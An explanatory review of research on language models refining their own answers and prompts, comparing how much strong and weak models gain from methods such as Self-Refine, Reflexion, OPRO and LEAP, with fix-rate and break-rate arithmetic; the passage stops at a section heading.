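# Why self-refinement by prompting helps strong language models more than weak ones

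## How a model refines its own prompts and answers

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. Its output depends on the prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Changing the weights is expensive, and for many commercial models only the developer can do it. Changing the prompt costs very little, and since 2023 researchers have had models do much of that work themselves. In self-refinement, a model does a task, writes an analysis of its mistakes and uses the analysis to try to do better, without any change to its weights. In several experiments, this helped strong models but did little for weak ones or even harmed them, though a few experiments found the reverse.

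Self-refinement can refer to two procedures. Answer refinement revises a model's answer to a single question, while prompt refinement rewrites the instruction that the model receives with every question in a task. In both cases, the model is called the base model here, although it is often a finished chat model. It acts as the solver when it answers questions and as the critic when it analyses the solver's errors.

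### One round of answer refinement

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form of answer refinement, in which a single model writes both the answers and the feedback. The model first writes an answer from a prompt containing the question and some worked examples. It then writes feedback from a second prompt containing the question and that answer. A third prompt adds the feedback, and the model writes a new answer. The second and third steps repeat, with all earlier drafts and feedback kept in the prompt, until the feedback contains a stop marker or the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in the paper's experiments.

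One example from Madaan and colleagues starts with a short program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the program is slow because it uses brute force, and that it could use the formula n(n+1)/2 instead. In the third call, the model returns a one-line function that uses the formula. The model is prompted for this kind of feedback, which points to a particular part of the answer and proposes a concrete change. The effect of such specific feedback varies a lot between tasks. When Madaan and colleagues replaced it with generic feedback, the score on rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no feedback it fell to 0. On speeding up code, the score fell only from 27.5 to 26.0 with generic feedback and to 24.8 with none.

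*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar loop for agents, meaning models that act in an environment over many steps. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a third call writes a reflection on what went wrong. The reflection is added to a memory that holds one to three reflections, and the actor restarts the task with that memory in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt.

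In one transcript, the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a text-based bedroom. The actor finds the mug on desk 1, where the list of objects also includes a lamp. It then walks to desk 2, which has no lamp, tries twice to switch one on, and fails the trial. The reflection attributes the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. The diagnosis seems a bit off, since the actor's real mistake was acting as if desk 2 had a lamp. But the location is correct, which is enough for the actor to succeed on the second trial by going straight to desk 1, taking the mug and turning on the lamp.

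### One round of prompt refinement

Prompt refinement starts from a draft instruction and a set of questions with known answers. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the solver answers a batch of 64 questions under the current prompt, and the program keeps the ones the solver got wrong. The critic receives the prompt with four of these errors at a time and lists reasons why the prompt could have led to them. Pryzant and colleagues call each reason a "gradient", after the quantity that steers ordinary training. The model then rewrites the prompt to address each reason, and a paraphrasing step adds some variants. The loop scores the candidates on random samples of the labelled questions and carries the best four into the next round. The solver can use the final prompt on new questions with no further analysis and no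 labels.

Their lie-detection task shows how a round can go wrong. In the starting prompt, Yes means that a statement is a lie and No means that it isn't. The solver answered No for a senator's claim that small businesses were closing in record numbers, which the dataset marks as a lie. The critic's explanation, a sensible one, is that the prompt doesn't mention the speaker's possible biases. The rewritten prompt does mention them, but it also changes the question to whether the statement is "true (Yes) or false (No)", which swaps the meaning of the two labels. A solver that followed the new prompt literally would be marked wrong on every statement it judged correctly. Scoring the candidate prompts before adopting one guards against edits like this.

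Some loops skip that safeguard. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, call selection "naive" when each new prompt replaces the old one immediately, and "validated" when it must first beat the old one on held-out questions. They also doubt that the critic's written reasons work like gradients. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout, they gave the critic deliberately false reference answers and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of three sets of hard questions. With 30 naive runs per set-up but only 5 validated ones, the test could reliably detect only large losses, and only in the naive runs. They guess that the rewriting mostly fixes the answer format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and seldom draws on any particular error. If so, a better score after prompt refinement is weak evidence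 that the critic diagnosed the mistakes correctly.

A model can even improve prompts without analyzing errors. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a list of earlier instructions with their scores, plus a few sample questions, and asked for a new instruction with a higher score. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the solver scored 80.2% with the best prompt they found, compared with 71.8% with the well-known "Let's think step by step." This approach is a useful comparison for any method whose gains are attributed to reflection.

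### Four steps

The procedures have different names but involve the same four tasks: noticing an error, explaining it, writing an instruction that would prevent or repair it, and following that instruction. They differ in how they assign these tasks.

| Step | Madaan and colleagues | Shinn and colleagues | Pryzant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The model's feedback | The evaluator | The labels |
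| Explaining | The same feedback | The reflection | The critic's reasons |
| Writing an instruction | The change that the feedback proposes | The plan that the reflection ends on | The rewritten prompt |
| Following | The revised answer | The next trial | The solver's answers to new questions |

If an error is repaired only when all four steps succeed, their success rates multiply. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time repairs about 41% of its errors, while one that succeeds half the time repairs about 6%. So weak models could seem to lack the ability to repair errors when they are only moderately worse at each step. Real loops repair more errors than these figures suggest, because a second attempt sometimes comes out right by luck or, as with the mug, from a half-right explanation.

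### Outside help

A correctness signal is outside information on whether an answer was right, such as a label, a score or a failed program test. It takes over the first step, and in answer refinement it also keeps the model from changing answers that were already right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the loop with and without this signal. When labels stopped the loop at the first right answer, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, it scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 38.1% on CommonSenseQA after one round. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop on CommonSenseQA to wrong options that look relevant, because a request to review the answer nudges the model towards one of them.

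The gain with labels also deserves some suspicion. Going from 75.8% to 89.7% means correcting 57% of the wrong answers. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question and the loop allowed two retries, so guessing blindly among the untried options would correct 50%. Huang and colleagues themselves object that someone who already has the right answers has little reason to ask the model. This objection doesn't apply to prompt refinement, which uses labels only for practice questions. It applies less to programming, since one can run a test without knowing the solution.

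Shinn and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems, using tests the model wrote itself. It solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% with the full loop. Without the tests it solved 52%, because it had no way to stop early and went on editing programs that already worked. With the tests but no reflection, it solved 60%. A gap of eight percentage points is only four problems, but the results suggest that noticing errors and explaining them both help.

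In self-refinement proper, the critic is the same model as the solver, but help can also come from a different critic. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts methods that use teacher models and outside verifiers as self-improvement, provided that the loop runs without people. Current tools often pair two models. DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, a guide to one prompt optimizer in a popular programming library, gives the standard configuration as GPT-4o for the reflections and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the task. This is sensible engineering, but a gain from it is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini can analyse its own errors. The same ambiguity arose when Madaan and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model that solved 24.18% of a set of math problems. When ChatGPT wrote the feedback and revised the answers, the figure rose to 40.5%. ChatGPT alone solved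 74.8%, so the improved score reflects the pair's ability rather than Vicuna's alone.

### Counting what refinement gains and loses

Whatever happens inside the loop, its effect on accuracy comes down to two numbers. The fix rate $r$ is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. The break rate $b$ is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. With an initial accuracy of $a$, the change in accuracy is

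$$(1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

The first term is what the wrong answers contribute and the second is what the right answers lose.

Suppose a hypothetical model starts with accuracy $a=0.9$, fixes 30% of its errors and breaks 5% of its right answers. It gains 3 points and loses 4.5, for a net loss of 1.5. A second model that starts at $a=0.4$, with a fix rate of only 10% and the same break rate, gains 6 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 4. The first model fixes errors at three times the rate of the second, but its accuracy still falls because it has many more right answers to break. Accuracy rises only if the ratio of the fix rate to the break rate, $r/b$, exceeds $a/(1-a)$, which is 9 for the first model and about 0.67 for the second.

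If a signal stops the loop on right answers, $b$ is zero. The gain is then $(1-a)r$, which cannot be negative, and the first model now gains 3 points. Prompt refinement cannot skip the questions that the old prompt handled well. A new prompt applies to every question, so it can always make some answers worse. Validated selection only checks that the total score has not gone down on the held-out questions.

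Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, published the formula in an equivalent form and measured both rates for eleven models. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, with a fix rate of 44.9% and a break rate of 8.3%. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, with a fix rate of 23.9% and a break rate of 3.2%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell even though it changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama3-8B did. With Llama3-8B's rates and its own starting accuracy, it would have fallen by 4.9 points.

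These figures describe second attempts without written error analysis, since the procedure only asked the question again. The two fix rates also cover different questions. The few problems that GPT-4 Turbo got wrong were presumably harder than the many that Llama3-8B got wrong, so GPT-4 Turbo's lower fix rate doesn't necessarily mean it was worse at correcting itself.

The fix rate and the break rate also tend to move together. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to be critical, its average fix rate over three benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, and its break rate rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. A prompt that urged confidence lowered both. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates to analyze other multi-step procedures, and cites Liu and Meng, who arrived at them independently.

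The fix and break rates also relate to the four steps. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) defines the fix rate as the chance of flagging a wrong claim (detection) times the chance that revision then corrects it (repair). The break rate is the chance of flagging a correct claim times the chance that the needless revision makes it wrong. Better detection therefore does little to raise the fix rate when the chance of repair is near zero, for instance because the model never learned the relevant fact.

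Repeating the loop doesn't help a model that loses accuracy in the first round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards $r/(r+b)$ from any starting point. The first invented model falls towards 85.7% and the second rises towards 66.7%. The paper's predicted curves closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds on eight models, though again the loop only repeated the question. With $b=0$, the limit is 100% for any model that ever fixes a wrong answer, which is another reason to distrust large gains from loops that use labels.

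### What "strong" and "weak" mean

Researchers rank models by size (the number of weights), by benchmark score before refinement, or by generation, and these rankings don't always agree. *Confidence v.s. Critique* reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.9% on GSM8K, while the older Deepseek-67B, with more than nine times as many weights, scored 82.4%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% and Deepseek-67B scored 69.8%, so which of the two is stronger depends on the task.

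Which models count as strong also depends on the date. Madaan and colleagues counted GPT-3.5 among the strongest models available in 2023, but GPT-4o-mini, the cheap solver in DSPy's example, is better. A finding that "weak models cannot refine themselves" therefore holds for particular models on particular tasks, and a later small model may well succeed where an earlier one failed.

When strength means initial score, it is the $a$ in the formula. At equal fix and break rates, a model with a higher $a$ gains less from refinement because it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. So where strong models gain more points, they must be fixing a larger share of their errors, or breaking a smaller share of their right answers, by enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

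## How the gain from the same procedure differs between models

Several groups have run the same full self-refinement procedure on a range of models and compared the gains. Much of the belief that weak models cannot refine themselves comes from such experiments in 2023 and 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed even the strongest models tested then, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved.

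### Searching by score alone

OPRO (optimization by prompting) is the score-based search from *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, which tested it mostly on large models. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the procedure with smaller models on GSM8K. Each model proposed the instructions and solved the problems. An instruction here was an opening phrase for the model's answer, such as "Let's think step by step." In each of 100 rounds, the model received a prompt with the 20 best instructions so far, their scores, and three sample problems. It then wrote eight new instructions, which the program scored on about 258 training problems.

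| Model | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO's phrase | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.3% | 29.8% | +5.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.8% | 31.2% | −1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 32.1% | −5.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 39.4% | 28.0% | −11.4 |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 76.9% | +5.6 |

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr conclude that small models, in which they include Llama-2-70B, cannot optimize their own prompts. They do not discuss Llama-2-7B, the weakest of the five models, whose gain was within a tenth of a point of Gemini-Pro's.

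Oddly, the winning phrase for both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with word problems. With this opening, the 7B model outscored the 70B model. Gemini-Pro's winning phrase was more relevant, since it referred to grade-school mathematics and a rigorous method.

Luck probably affected these results. A score on 258 problems has a standard error of about three points, and a search that keeps the best of 800 candidates tends to pick ones that scored well by chance. That may be how Llama-2-70B ended up with a phrase 11 points worse than a well-known one. The wording of the request mattered even more. Given four versions of it, Llama-2-13B found phrases that scored 10.4%, 17.6%, 22.8% and 31.2%, and the table shows the best of the four. The 21-point spread between these scores is larger than any gain or loss in the table, so a different request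 could easily have changed the ranking of the models.

Llama-2-13B also showed signs of a real weakness in an OPRO warm-up experiment, where it had to lower the value of a function by proposing a new pair of numbers, given earlier pairs and their values. The output printed in the paper contains a complaint that gradient descent isn't working and a request for the user to find a better pair. But OPRO shows the model only scores, never its mistakes, so failing at this task is not the same as failing to analyse errors.

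The same is true of an experiment that refines programs instead of prompts. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) uses a short "improver", a program that prompts a model for better versions of some code and keeps the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, it can be run on itself. Its score is the average quality of the solutions it produces for a task, in this case finding the hidden rule behind labelled strings of ten bits when a few of the labels are wrong.

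With GPT-4, the average score on new instances of the task rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement, but it fell with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65% against 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lower start mainly to its more ambitious solutions, such as training a small neural network, which ran out of time. The lower start cannot explain why GPT-3.5 got worse, though it did give GPT-4 slightly more room to improve.

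Zelikman and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's ideas were often sensible, such as genetic algorithms or local search, but its code for them was too simple or wrong. One of its strategies gave each line of a program a small chance of having random bits of text replaced, which a short solution could survive but the longer improver could not. Mixtral mostly made harmless changes, such as better documentation, and its performance declined more slowly. GPT-4's improvements carried over to other problems. An improver from one of its better runs beat the original on five new tasks, and on one of them, a standard logic problem, it raised the score from 21.2% to 75.1%. The comparison suggests that the models differ in their ability to write working code, but it includes only five GPT-4 runs.

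### Learning from mistakes on practice questions

Two other procedures do make the model analyse errors. One is LEAP, introduced in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024), in which the same model did every step. The model answered each of the few worked examples that a prompt often already contains, usually three, 15 times. It then saw its wrong answers next to the correct solutions, explained each mistake and wrote down a principle for avoiding it. The principles went into the prompt for all test questions, either in full or condensed into about five points.

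One principle from a logic task was that a double negation cancels out. GPT-3.5 got the right answer when it had this principle, but without it evaluated "not not False" as True.

The gains among commercial models were uneven. On DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, GPT-4 rose from 72.1% to 79.6% with the full principles. The newer GPT-4-turbo, which started at 83.4%, and GPT-3.5, which started at 63.2%, each rose by only 0.2 points. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, GPT-3.5 gained 3.5 points and GPT-4 gained 3.0, while Gemini Pro lost 4.6. Gemini Pro's principles seemed correct to the researchers but were wordy, repetitive and too closely tied to the examples. On two sets of math problems, no commercial model's score changed by more than 1.6 points.

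On average across the 27 difficult tasks in Big-Bench Hard, LEAP's full principles raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and Gemini Pro's by 0.2, and lowered GPT-3.5's by 0.8. The order fits the idea that stronger models benefit more, though the effects are tiny. The paper's summary looks more favorable, with at least one version of the principles beating the baseline in 37 of 42 combinations of task and model. But those combinations cover only 14 tasks, which the researchers picked because the differences were most meaningful, and counting the better of two versions makes the method look more effective.

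The paper also reports how many individual answers changed. It doesn't name the model for these counts, but the starting scores match GPT-3.5's. Leaving out one task whose counts contradict the paper's other results, 303 wrong answers became right (19% of the wrong answers) and 345 right answers became wrong (7% of the right answers). At a starting accuracy of 74%, the first rate would have to be 2.9 times the second for accuracy to stay the same, but it was 2.5 times. GPT-3.5 did learn something from its mistakes, but the new prompt slightly lowered its overall accuracy.

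Open models did worse. Zhang, Madaan and colleagues found that they wrote useful principles but didn't follow them. To check this, they gave Llama-2-70B principles written by GPT-4:

| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | 52.5% | 16.2% |
| Its own, in full | 50.6% | 13.8% |
| Its own, condensed | 47.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4's, in full | 49.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4's, condensed | 51.0% | 13.8% |

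This comparison is one of the few that point to a particular step. If better principles don't help, the trouble is presumably in following them. However, GPT-4's principles raised GPT-4's scores by at most one point on these two benchmarks, so Llama never had much to gain. The loss still needs explaining, and a longer prompt full of loosely relevant advice might distract a weak model even if it can follow instructions.

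A more recent procedure uses more practice questions. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Yuzheng Cai, Siqi Cai and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each of 100 math problems five times. When some attempts at a problem succeeded and others failed, the model summarized the attempts, explained the difference and wrote a short lesson. It then added, deleted or rewrote entries in a growing list of lessons. After three passes over the problems, the model received the list in its prompt for AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. The models could also run code.

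| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.5% → 14.9% | 9.6% → 11.4% | 2% and 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.1% → 33.5% | 19.5% → 25.4% | 6% and 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 80.0% → 82.7% | 67.9% → 73.3% | 14% and 17% |

Qwen3-32B gained the most points, ahead of the far stronger DeepSeek model. As a share of each model's initial errors, however, the gains rank in the same order as the initial scores. This second measure seems fairer here because DeepSeek had only 20 points left to gain on the 2024 problems, and its remaining errors were presumably on the hardest ones. Neither measure ranks the models by size. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many weights as Qwen3-32B, but it is the weaker model and gained least on both measures.

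There is also some evidence that the analysis itself helped DeepSeek. When the model wrote the same number of lessons without working through any attempts, its scores slipped to 79.8% and 67.3%. This test was not repeated on the Qwen models.

Cai and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from web research, where the model has to find answers by browsing. They suggest that a capable model is a prerequisite for the method, because QwQ-32B fell from 27.5% to 25.5% while DeepSeek rose from 66.7% to 68.6%. But this test had only 51 questions, and each score changed by just one question, from 14 right answers to 13 for QwQ-32B and from 34 to 35 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek also improved on the full benchmark, from 63.2% to 67.8%, but they didn't run QwQ-32B on it.

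### Revising single answers

Madaan and colleagues ran their feedback and revision loop on three OpenAI models and seven tasks. The table gives the gain in points for each.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 21.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
| Dialogue responses | 27.2 | 19.8 | 49.2 |
| Speeding up code | 8.2 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| Making code readable | 13.9 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
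| Math problems | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 14.8 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| Sentences with up to 30 required concepts | 9.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 |

GPT-4 gained the most on five of the seven tasks. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) gained less than the older GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, on three of them, so the order isn't consistent among the weaker models.

The largest gains measure how often judges preferred the revised answer, not how much accuracy improved. In dialogue, GPT-4 went from 25.4 to 74.6. These are the shares of votes for the first answer and the revised one in a direct comparison, so they add up to 100, as do the scores for each of the other two models. The gain of 49.2 points therefore means that judges preferred GPT-4's revision about three times out of four. Its low starting score doesn't mean that it was worse at dialogue than GPT-3.5, which started at 36.4. GPT-4 also did some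 of the judging. Its verdicts had a reported correlation of 68% to 82% with human preferences, but it may well overrate revisions that were guided by its own criteria.

The required-concepts task is scored automatically, so it avoids these problems. GPT-4 rose from 15 to 45, ChatGPT from 44 to 67 and GPT-3.5 from 28 to 37. GPT-4 gained the most points but still finished far behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT gained 41% of the points it had been missing, GPT-4 35% and GPT-3.5 13%. GPT-4 and ChatGPT both clearly improved more than GPT-3.5, but which of the two improved more depends on the measure.

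On math problems, the choice of model made no difference to the gain from self-refinement. GPT-4 started at 92.9% and had little room to improve, but GPT-3.5 started at 64.1% and did not improve either. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to errors that the models failed to notice.

"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" tried the procedure on one weak model, Vicuna-13B, which failed to carry it out. Vicuna often didn't write feedback in the required format. When the researchers supplied the feedback, it often repeated its old answer or invented a conversation. They suspect that Vicuna, which was trained on conversations, couldn't follow prompts made up of worked examples. If so, the experiment tested Vicuna's ability to handle the format more than its ability to correct itself, and a simpler prompt might have given a different result.

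Shinn and colleagues reported that the ability to self-correct emerges in stronger, larger models. Their evidence comes from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. StarChat-beta, an open programming model, solved 26% both with and without reflection, averaged over eight trials, while GPT-4 rose from 80% to 91%. Their other comparison, on 100 HotpotQA questions, doesn't support the claim. Three OpenAI models could reflect on their wrong answers and try again. The loop stopped once an answer matched the known correct one, so the share of wrong answers each model fixed can be calculated directly from its scores before and after.

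| Model | Relevant text supplied | Model searches Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 17 of 40 errors fixed (43%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14 of 43 (33%) | 12 of 74 (16%) |
| GPT-4 | 12 of 32 (38%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |

The oldest model fixed the largest share of its errors in both settings. With so few questions, the differences in the first column could easily be chance, but the gap in the second is harder to attribute to chance. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may have been harder, but it made only nine fewer errors than text-davinci-003 when the models searched Wikipedia, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 fixed 12 errors and text-davinci-003 fixed 25. There is no sign in these results that reflection helped GPT-4 more. The pattern may differ from StarChat's because on HotpotQA the models were told for certain when an answer was wrong, while on HumanEval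 they had to rely on tests they wrote themselves.

The most recent comparison uses reasoning models, which learn in training to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *From Harm to Help*: Qwen3-1.7B and two models with 7 and 14 billion weights that learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In their own method, I2S+, which uses no labels, the model first studies a similar solved problem and drafts its reasoning. Then, for up to three rounds, it suggests a correction, reviews the suggestion and revises the draft.

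On AIME 2025, the refinement rounds added 1.33 points for the 1.7B model, 3.33 for the 7B model and 6.00 for the 14B model. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a clear effect of scale. The gains are averages over five runs of 30 problems, so they amount to 2, 5 and 9 extra correct answers out of 150. Each gain comes from the best of three rounds, chosen after the results were known. This selection is less worrying because the order of the models is the same in every round.

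The same paper also reports results for the plain Self-Refine loop of Madaan and colleagues. The next table compares its effect with that of the I2S+ rounds, measured after the third round for every model. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 graded the engineering and general questions against answers it had written itself.

| Change in points | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-14B |
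|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, Self-Refine | −1.3 | +3.3 | +6.7 |
| AIME 2025, I2S+ rounds | +0.7 | +3.3 | +6.0 |
| GPQA, Self-Refine | +1.6 | +2.9 | +1.2 |
| GPQA, I2S+ rounds | +2.1 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| Engineering, Self-Refine | −3.2 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Engineering, I2S+ rounds | −0.4 | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| General, Self-Refine | −3.6 | −0.8 | +3.5 |
| General, I2S+ rounds | −0.5 | −3.5 | +1.8 |

The 14B model gained in all eight rows, the 7B model in five and the 1.7B model in three. Many of the differences are small, and the gains on GPQA don't follow the order of model size. Still, these results are probably the best evidence in the group that stronger models gain more from refinement, since they cover two procedures and four kinds of question.

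Refinement also uses extra computation, which could instead go toward fresh attempts. Wang and colleagues compared Self-Refine with a majority vote over three independent answers on AIME. The vote scored higher for the two smaller models, with 39.3% against 34.7% for the 1.7B model and 46.7% against 45.3% for the 7B model. Only the 14B model did better with Self-Refine, scoring 56.7% against 51.3%. A vote over 32 answers slightly beat the full I2S+ method on AIME for all three models, so sampling more answers could match even the 14B model's gain there.

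### Separating strength from other differences

Across these experiments, weaker models more often improve little or get worse. This doesn't show that a model's strength causes the gain, because the models usually differ in many other ways. GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, for example, had different developers, training data and training methods. Researchers may also have developed their prompts on the stronger models, which would put the weaker ones at a disadvantage.

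Comparing models within one family comes closest to varying strength alone, but the only two such comparisons here disagree. Under OPRO, the 7B Llama-2 model gained 5.6 points, the next larger one lost 1.5, and the largest lost 11.4. Of the two models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, the larger gained more in six of the eight rows above. The results may differ because OPRO gives a model nothing to analyse, so being better at analysis is no advantage. But the OPRO results also depended heavily on chance and wording, and two families are too few to support a firm conclusion.

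Most of these experiments also measure only the scores before and after refinement, so they don't show which step a weak model fails at. StarChat-beta's score could have stayed at 26% because its tests missed the bugs, its reflections misdiagnosed them, or it ignored correct reflections.

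## Whether a model can tell that its answer is wrong

A model has to detect an error before it can explain or repair it. Without outside feedback on whether its answer is correct, the model has to judge the answer itself, and in 2023 two groups of researchers found that the models of the time were bad at this.

### Reviewing answers without labels

When Huang and colleagues withheld the labels, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA dropped. This was part of a larger test in which four models answered each question, reviewed their answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 on the full benchmarks and the other three models on samples of 200 questions.

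| Accuracy at first → after one round → after two | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 79.5% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% → 88.0% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% → 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 75.1% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 38.1% → 41.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% → 43.5% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 37.5% → 36.5% |

Every model ended below its starting score on both benchmarks. On CommonSenseQA, the two GPT-4 models lost one or two points and the two weaker models lost about 30. Losses tracked model strength less closely on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 lost less than GPT-4.

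The GPT-4 models lost little accuracy mainly because they tended to keep their first answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were more confident, or less easily swayed by a request to look for problems. A model could be either without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, since a model that never changed its answers would have a break rate of zero without detecting any errors.

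The wording of the request also mattered a lot for Llama-2. Its GSM8K score fell to 43.5% after one round when it was asked to report any serious problems with its answer, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain.

Huang and colleagues also re-examined Self-Refine's required-concepts task, where refinement had raised ChatGPT's score to 67. The original prompt didn't clearly state that all the concepts had to appear, and only the feedback stage made this clear. When the first prompt included the requirement, a version of GPT-3.5 scored 81.8 before any refinement, and refinement then lowered the score to 75.1. So at least part of the original gain came from a better description of the task, and the model didn't need to notice its own mistakes to benefit from that.

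Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruct-of-Reflection*, saw similar instability when GPT-3.5 revised its answers over several rounds, even when it could consult the output of tools. With tools, GPT-4's answers to GSM8K problems were stable in 94.3% of cases, while Llama-2-7B's were unstable in 89%. The researchers attribute this difference to model size. But an answer that is right in every round counts as stable, so a model that usually gets the problem right at first will look stable even if it is poor at judging its own answers.

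### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model failed to find its mistakes or found them and couldn't fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They had PaLM 2, a Google model, write step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them. Human annotators then marked the first wrong step in each solution for four kinds of puzzle, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. The annotators had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly.

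A wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In one solution the words to sort are "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The fourth step drops "hypochlorite" from the list, yet the final answer contains all four words in the right order.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. With the prompt that worked best for each model, GPT-4 was right 52.9% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 48.3%, PaLM 2 24.7%, Gemini Pro 16.1% and GPT-3.5 14.8%. Only PaLM 2 was judging its own solutions. Accuracy also varied widely by task. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about each step, it found the right location in 90.7% of the object-tracking solutions and 10.3% of the logical deductions.

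To start refining an answer, a model may only need to notice that it is wrong. In the test by Tyen and colleagues, 85% of the sampled answers were wrong, so a rule that called every answer wrong would score 78 on their measure. When the models judged one step at a time without written reasoning, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo each beat this rule on four of the five tasks, GPT-3.5 on one, and PaLM 2 on none. This is fairly direct evidence that the stronger models of 2023 were better at noticing wrong answers, although they were judging another model's errors.

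Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could correct its answer when given the true location of the mistake. They cut the solution off just before the wrong step, sampled a different step and let the model finish. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. They conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck.

That seems only partly right. Even with the mistake's location supplied, more than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong. When the program cut the solution at a random step instead, PaLM 2 still fixed roughly half as many answers on four of the five tasks, so a good part of the improvement came from having a second try. The experiment also doesn't test the middle step of the self-refinement loop, because the model never had to explain the mistake.

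Finding mistakes seems to be a skill that training can supply separately from general ability. Tyen and colleagues trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes in four of the five tasks and tested it on the fifth. In four of the five combinations, it did better than the large version did when prompted with a whole solution. In other tests, too, stronger models were not always better. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 comparison of eleven models on identifying and correcting errors in mathematics, ranked GPT-4 first but found Llama-2-7B about as good as GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

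The biggest change since 2023 is the arrival of reasoning models, which often question and revise their own steps before answering. Some also gain from a separate round of review without labels, as the 14-billion-parameter model in *From Harm to Help* did. The blanket claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date. Locating an error stayed hard for longer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports failures by models asked to locate the error in a wrong math solution, even when they could see a correct one.

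### How much a model gains by filtering its own answers

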